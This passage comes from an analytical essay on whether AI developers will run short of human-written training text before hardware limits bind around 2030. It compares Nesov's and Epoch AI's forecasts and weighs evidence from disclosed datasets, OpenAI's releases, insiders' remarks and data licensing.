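Epoch AI also reported predictions that post-training might soon use as much compute as pretraining. This would delay a text shortage, because reasoning training uses far less human-written text. If half of a 2e29 FLOP budget went to post-training, pretraining would use 1e29 FLOP and need 29 per cent fewer tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would still need 577 trillion tokens, more than the middle estimate of 462 trillion.

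### Why Nesov expected text to run out sooner

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expected natural text to run out around 2028 or 2029. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the projected run of 5e28 FLOP would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, and Nesov doubted that so much repetition would work well. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 14 passes are equivalent to about 970 trillion fresh tokens, enough for a run of only 2.4e28 FLOP.

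Nesov and Epoch AI actually started with nearly the same supply of text. Epoch AI's adjustments for quality and repetition and Nesov's five passes over about 100 trillion unique tokens both give 500 trillion effective tokens, so the disagreement comes from the ratio and from images and video:

| Supply | 20 tokens per parameter | 240 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, 500 trillion tokens | 7.5e28 FLOP | 6.3e27 FLOP |
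| With images and video, 900 trillion tokens | 2.4e29 FLOP | 2.0e28 FLOP |

Raising the ratio lowers the data limit by a factor of 12, while adding images and video raises it by a factor of 3.2. The data limit exceeds the middle hardware limit only if the ratio is low and images and video are counted in full. Nesov also mentioned video, but as a likely use for spare compute once text became scarce.

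Nesov revised the forecast in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* (2026). The new version still has a shortage, but a more manageable one:

| Year | Training compute | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed | Shortage of unique data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3e27 FLOP | 120 | 161 trillion | None |
| 2028 | 2e28 FLOP | 240 | 894 trillion | 4.5-fold |
| 2031 | 2.2e29 FLOP | 240 | 2,966 trillion | 15-fold |

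The token counts follow from the compute and the ratios. Dividing the last two counts by their shortages gives about 200 trillion unique tokens in both cases, twice as many as in the 2025 example.

Nesov now assumes developers would make up for a data shortage equally with a larger model and more passes over the data, based on a result from Lovelace and colleagues. In 2028 the model would be about twice the ideal size and train for about two passes. In 2031 it would be about four times the ideal size and train for about four passes. Between 2026 and 2028, training compute grows 15-fold and greater sparsity doubles the effect of that compute, for a 30-fold gain. Nesov guesses that the data shortage would reduce this gain to about 20-fold. The shortage would slow progress, but developers would still have good reason to train the larger model.

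Slower hardware growth also gives developers more time. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion, assumes training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 5 gigawatts between 2029 and 2031. With the chips assumed for 2030, a four-month run on a 5-gigawatt system would reach about 1e29 FLOP, half the middle hardware limit.

The ratio of 240 tokens per parameter is disputed. A commenter on Nesov's revision argued for Farseer, a newer scaling law in which the best ratio rises with compute. The older formula's errors on Farseer's data were systematic, which suggests that it misses part of the pattern. Nesov replied that the experiments stopped at 3e21 FLOP. Nesov kept the ratio constant, mainly for lack of a good reason to expect it to change. If the commenter is right, even 240 could be too low for a run of 2e29 FLOP, and text would run short sooner.

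Sparse models reach the data limit at less compute than dense ones, but they may use the text equally well. Nesov reads Abnar and colleagues' results as showing that a model at about 1:30 sparsity needs six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one, but only a sixth of the compute for the same performance. With 350 trillion effective tokens, the data limit is 1.8e28 FLOP for a dense model at 40 tokens per active parameter and 3.1e27 FLOP for a sparse one at 240. By this reading, the two models would perform about equally well, and the sparse one would need less hardware.

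### Where extra compute might stop helping

In the revision, Nesov assumes that larger models and repeated text will keep helping. Results from Chai and Xiong suggest that the benefits could end not far above the data limit. With 1 billion unique tokens, their formula predicts the lowest loss for a model with 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 epochs, which takes about 1e19 FLOP. Beyond that point, more parameters and more epochs both raised the predicted loss. With half as much text, the best run used about a quarter of the compute.

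If the maximum useful compute keeps growing with the square of the amount of unique text, 100 trillion tokens would support at most about 1e29 FLOP, a much lower ceiling than Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies. A lack of data would then stop improvement, rather than just make it more expensive, before a developer reached the middle hardware limit.

The calculation extends the pattern to a dataset 100,000 times larger, so it is weak evidence for a ceiling in 2030. Better training settings, such as strong weight decay, could also raise the ceiling. But the calculation shows how much the case for continued growth depends on repeated data working as well in very large models as in small ones.

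### Assumptions that reverse the answer

With the middle estimate of all data, a dense model has a data limit of 6.4e28 FLOP, about a third of the middle hardware limit. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them could put hardware first:

| Assumption | Unfavourable value | Data limit | Favourable value | Data limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique text | 30 trillion tokens | 8.5e27 FLOP | 300 trillion tokens | 5.1e29 FLOP |
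| Multiplier for repetition | 2 | 2.1e28 FLOP | 8 | 3.3e29 FLOP |
| Images, video and audio | 1 trillion text-equivalent tokens | 5.4e28 FLOP | 200 trillion, used twice | 2.0e29 FLOP |
| Multiplier for synthetic text | 1 | 4.4e28 FLOP | 2 | 1.8e29 FLOP |
| Tokens per parameter | 240 | 5.3e27 FLOP | 20 | 6.4e28 FLOP |

For a dense model, hardware would become the first limit instead of data if developers had 300 trillion unique tokens of text, or if repeating text multiplied the effective supply by eight. Neither figure has strong support. To get 300 trillion unique tokens, developers would need access to nearly all of the web and would have to keep two fifths of it, and nobody has published a test of an eightfold multiplier near this scale. But smaller underestimates of the text supply would be enough to change the answer. With 150 trillion unique tokens and a multiplier of five, the data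 limit would be 2.8e29 FLOP. The case for data coming first is therefore not very secure if leading models are dense.

The conclusion that data will be the first limit is much more secure if the models are sparse. At 120 tokens per active parameter, every data limit in the first four rows falls by a factor of six. Even 300 trillion unique tokens would then support only 8.5e28 FLOP, so no single favourable data assumption would make hardware the first limit at the middle hardware estimate. Several teams independently found this effect, so its direction is well supported, but its size in a 2030-scale run is much less certain.

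The third assumption is how much hardware one developer devotes to a single run. The low limit of 2e28 FLOP assumes a two-month run at one site, which current practice partly supports. A longer run across several sites looks feasible and could reach ten times as much compute, but it is harder to predict whether developers will want one. If they keep to short runs at one site, a dense model would reach the hardware limit first under the middle estimate of the data supply, while a sparse one would run short of text around 2030.

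## What AI developers have done since 2024

The scenarios for 2030 extrapolate from small experiments, but developers' decisions since 2024 give some evidence of whether text is already scarce. A developer running short of text would probably expand its datasets more slowly, repeat them more often, choose larger models and pay more for new material. But these choices can all have other causes, such as a shortage of chips, the cost of serving users or better returns from other kinds of training.

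### Disclosed training datasets

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often disclose how many tokens they trained on. This table combines Epoch AI's list of dataset sizes, which runs to August 2025, with developers' own reports, including *GLM-5* (2026) from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026):

| Model | Date | Processed tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Passes and synthetic text, where known |
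|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 70 billion | 214 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 39 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 37 billion | 405 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion | 17 billion | 2,350 | About 1.3 passes |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 22 billion | 1,640 | – |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 484 | Some factual text rewritten, mostly at most twice |
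| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 32 billion | 719 | – |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion | 13 billion | 1,310 | Up to about half synthetic |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 40 billion | 713 | Some synthetic text late in training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,460 | About one pass |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 673 | About one pass |

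The table gives 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, the figure Nesov cited, but Epoch AI lists 30 trillion. The two figures probably measure different things, because Epoch AI counts each data point once, however often a model trains on it (Our World in Data, 2026). Epoch AI's compute estimate for Scout, 4.1e24 FLOP, implies that the model processed 40 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 passes over 30 trillion. The same calculation for Llama 4 Maverick, which has the same number of active parameters, gives 22 trillion tokens, or less than one pass.

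Between April 2024 and April 2025, the largest number of training tokens in the table rose from 15 trillion to 40 trillion. This matches the 2.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found in *AI in 2030*, though its online list gives a faster 3.7-fold for language models. Llama 4 was trained on images as well as text, which accounts for some of the increase. Another year of 2.7-fold growth would have raised the largest number to 108 trillion by April 2026, but none of the 2026 models in the table used more than 33 trillion.

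Either a shortage of text or a shortage of compute would explain the slowdown. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7e24 FLOP, a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and about 1 per cent of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight developers are not training at the scale where text should run short first.

Comparing successive models from the same developer helps to separate the two explanations. DeepSeek used 2.9 times as much compute for V4-Pro as for V3, with 2.2 times as many tokens and 1.3 times as many active parameters. A developer short of text would have put more of the extra compute into parameters. Zhipu AI increased both tokens and active parameters by about a quarter between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

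Both companies also made their models sparser, cutting the share of active parameters from 5.5 to 3.1 per cent at DeepSeek and from 9.0 to 5.4 per cent at Zhipu AI. Nesov argued that scarce text should push developers towards less sparsity, so the shortage was apparently not yet severe enough to affect these designs.

Moonshot AI's newest model is a partial exception. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Kimi K2 had less than a third as many active parameters, and the active share rose slightly between the two models, from 3.2 to 3.7 per cent. Either a text shortage or much more compute could lead a developer to make these changes.

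Since DeepSeek-V3, the models in the table have used about 400 to 2,500 tokens per active parameter, well above the 40 to 240 that seems likely for a leading model in 2030. The ratios are high largely because models with fewer active parameters cost less to serve to users. Developers could not keep such high ratios in much larger runs without repeating or generating most of the text. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio, a run of 1e27 FLOP would process 335 trillion tokens, and one of 1e28 FLOP would process 1,060 trillion. A sharp fall in the ratio as runs grow would therefore be a plausible early sign of data scarcity.

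One entry in Epoch AI's list would change the trend if it were reliable. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. This looks like an estimate from compute, since dividing the listed 4.9e24 FLOP by six times the model's roughly 5 billion active parameters gives about 160 trillion. The compute may include reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, so the number of pretraining tokens could be much lower. Epoch AI lists only 23 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day, and it would be odd for OpenAI to have used such different amounts of text for the two models.

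### How developers changed their datasets

DeepSeek describes a pretraining collection of "more than 32T" tokens, which means it trained its two V4 models on only about one pass through the data. In most experiments, repeating text for up to four passes works almost as well as using new text, so a developer badly short of text would probably have made more than one pass. This suggests that DeepSeek was not badly short of text, but the evidence is weaker if its total already includes repeats of its best sources, as Olmo 3's final training mix does.

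DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on almost the same text, but V4-Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 55.2 per cent on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, while V4-Flash scored 30.1 per cent. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, their scores were almost equal, at 87.5 and 86.9 per cent. DeepSeek could therefore still use extra compute to improve factual recall without finding much new text. However, V4-Pro had 673 training tokens per active parameter, so the comparison does not show what happens when a model is too large for its data.

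Signs of scarcity are clearer in particular kinds of text. For GLM-5, Zhipu AI collected newer copies of public code and more web pages containing code, which increased its unique code tokens by 28 per cent. It also collected bug reports and the code changes that fixed them from a wider range of software projects. This produced about 10 million pairs, but only about 160 billion unique tokens. For programming languages with little public code, such as Scala, Swift and Lua, Zhipu AI trained separate classifiers to find better examples.

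Zhipu AI trained a classifier on Wikipedia entries and pages labelled by a language model, then used it to find uncommon factual knowledge in web pages that ordinary quality filters rate poorly. DeepSeek collected more text in languages other than English and Chinese, and more scientific papers and technical reports. These efforts are stronger evidence that useful text is unevenly distributed than that the total is running out, because a developer with plenty of general text might still do the same to improve its models' knowledge of rare subjects.

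Developers vary widely in their use of synthetic text. Arcee AI generated trillions of tokens for training, while Zhipu AI tried to keep all machine-written text out of its mathematics and science data. DeepSeek removed mass-produced web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. If human-written text had become very scarce at this scale, developers would have had more reason to accept machine-written pages.

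But both Chinese companies used generated or specially constructed material later in training. Zhipu AI added synthetic records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and used them more heavily towards the end. The web contains few examples of an AI system working through a long task with software tools, so developers would want such records even if the supply of books and web pages were unlimited.

Images are also becoming a normal part of pretraining. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that Moonshot AI trained on text and images together. Fine-tuning it on text alone then activated visual reasoning, and adding visual examples written by people made it generalise less well. Moonshot AI wanted the model to have visual skills, so its use of images is only weak evidence that it was running short of text.

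### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's 2025 releases seemed to be stronger evidence of a limit. In February it released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many users found disappointing. GPT-5 followed in August and used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 1e27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

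The change could have happened without a general shortage of text. A run of 1e27 FLOP would process 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 82 trillion at 40, both less than the middle estimate of 100 trillion unique tokens. A very sparse model trained at 240 tokens per active parameter would process 200 trillion, which is only two passes over that much text. OpenAI might have had much less usable text than the middle estimate, although Meta and Alibaba had already trained on around 40 trillion tokens.

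A shortage of chips fits the timing better. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to set aside about half its chips for three months. It also needed chips for experiments and for answering users, which took 44 per cent of its compute by one estimate.

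For a time, using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason also improved them about as much as more pretraining did, at a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model by the summer, and more reasoning training let it do so without waiting for new data centres.

The switch to reasoning training is ambiguous evidence of a text shortage. Reasoning training needs very little human-written text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that tens of millions of human-written tokens led to trillions of generated ones in the training of DeepSeek's R1. A developer short of text would have switched for this reason, but so would a developer with plenty of text that wanted faster progress for less money.

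The disappointment with GPT-4.5 is ambiguous evidence too. In You's view, OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a result he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. A shortage of good code could have held GPT-4.5 back, but Anthropic could draw on much the same public code and got better results from a smaller model. Better training methods more likely explain the difference.

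Grok 4 used a record amount of training compute, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks xAI "tried to brute force" its way to a result. His explanation comes from outside the company. The same person wrote the article quoting him and copy-edited the Epoch AI analysis it relies on, so the two sources are not fully independent.

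### Larger runs in 2026

If pretraining stopped growing because chips were scarce or because reasoning training offered cheaper gains, it should grow again. New data centres would provide more chips, and reasoning training would stop being the cheaper way to improve models as developers spent more on it. Epoch AI's researchers expected that post-training could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

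You expected no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Rough estimates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos suggest that developers reached this scale earlier, if most of the compute went to pretraining. In that case, a lack of text had not ended the growth of pretraining in 2025. But the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question, and a large share of the compute may have gone to reinforcement learning.

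If any developers are already short of general text, they are probably the ones training these very large models. They may be repeating much of their data, generating more of it or using fewer tokens per parameter than they would like.

Leading closed developers no longer publish token counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are running short of data. Epoch AI's list has no dataset size for any Claude or Gemini model, or for GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 3 or Grok 4. Developers might also withhold these figures to hide their methods from competitors or to give copyright owners less material for lawsuits, so the secrecy is not in itself evidence of a shortage. Because of this secrecy, the public figures come mostly from models trained with far less compute, where a shortage would be least visible.

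### What insiders have said

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another AI company, made the best-known insider argument for data scarcity in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He argued that developers had reached "peak data". Compute was still growing, but there was only one internet, so he expected pretraining in its existing form to end. He suggested that AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers might replace it.

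Members of the team that trained GPT-4.5 made a narrower claim in a video that OpenAI released in April 2025. They said that compute had been the main constraint on earlier models, but that data had become the constraint in some parts of the work on GPT-4.5. Their claim is more direct evidence than Sutskever's talk because they were describing a model they had just trained. They did not say how many tokens they had used or which kinds of data were short, so their account does not show that OpenAI had run out of usable web text.

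Other insiders gave different reasons for the pause, none of which depends on a shortage of text. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" but is on hold until the returns from reasoning training slow down. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that people had declared the end of pretraining before the largest new data centres were ready. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, stressed that developers need to get their algorithms right in smaller experiments before they commit to a long, expensive run.

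In 2026, Moonshot AI took a position similar to McGrew's. The newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes the company's view that pretraining now has to catch up with reinforcement learning and that developers should expand both. Moonshot AI reports that changes to the design, training and data of K3 made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. The company also chose to build a much larger model, which shows that it still expected pretraining to be worthwhile, though it could have expected this even if text was limited.

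The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Sutskever was discussing how long pretraining could keep growing, while McGrew and Pandey were explaining a pause in 2025. Text could become a serious constraint by 2030 even if chips and cheaper alternatives caused that pause. Most of these people had a professional interest in a particular approach to AI, and none of them published figures that would let others check their claims.

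### Licences, scanned books and commissioned data

Developers have also paid for data that they cannot collect from the open web. In the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic, a US judge described in 2025 how Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. A million books add only about 0.125 trillion tokens, less than half a per cent of the text used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthropic must therefore have bought the books mainly for the quality of their text or to obtain it lawfully, rather than for the number of tokens.

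Licensing deals are also weak evidence of a general shortage of text. Google's deal with Reddit and Meta's with News Corp are small expenses for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and the fees can also pay for live access and reduce the risk of lawsuits. Developers who expected a text shortage to leave much of their new hardware underused would have good reason to bid far more for large private archives.

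Spending on experts is larger. Mercor, one of several recruiters, pays its experts about $1.5 billion a year, but they write problems and corrections rather than large amounts of text for pretraining.

Epoch AI expected this kind of specialist data to become more valuable as models improved, above all hard problems whose solutions a computer can check. A model can generate many attempts at a single problem for reinforcement learning, so the problem's value depends little on how many tokens it contains. Demand for expert work is therefore good evidence that developers lack suitable problems and reliable corrections, but much weaker evidence that they lack enough ordinary text to pretrain a larger model.
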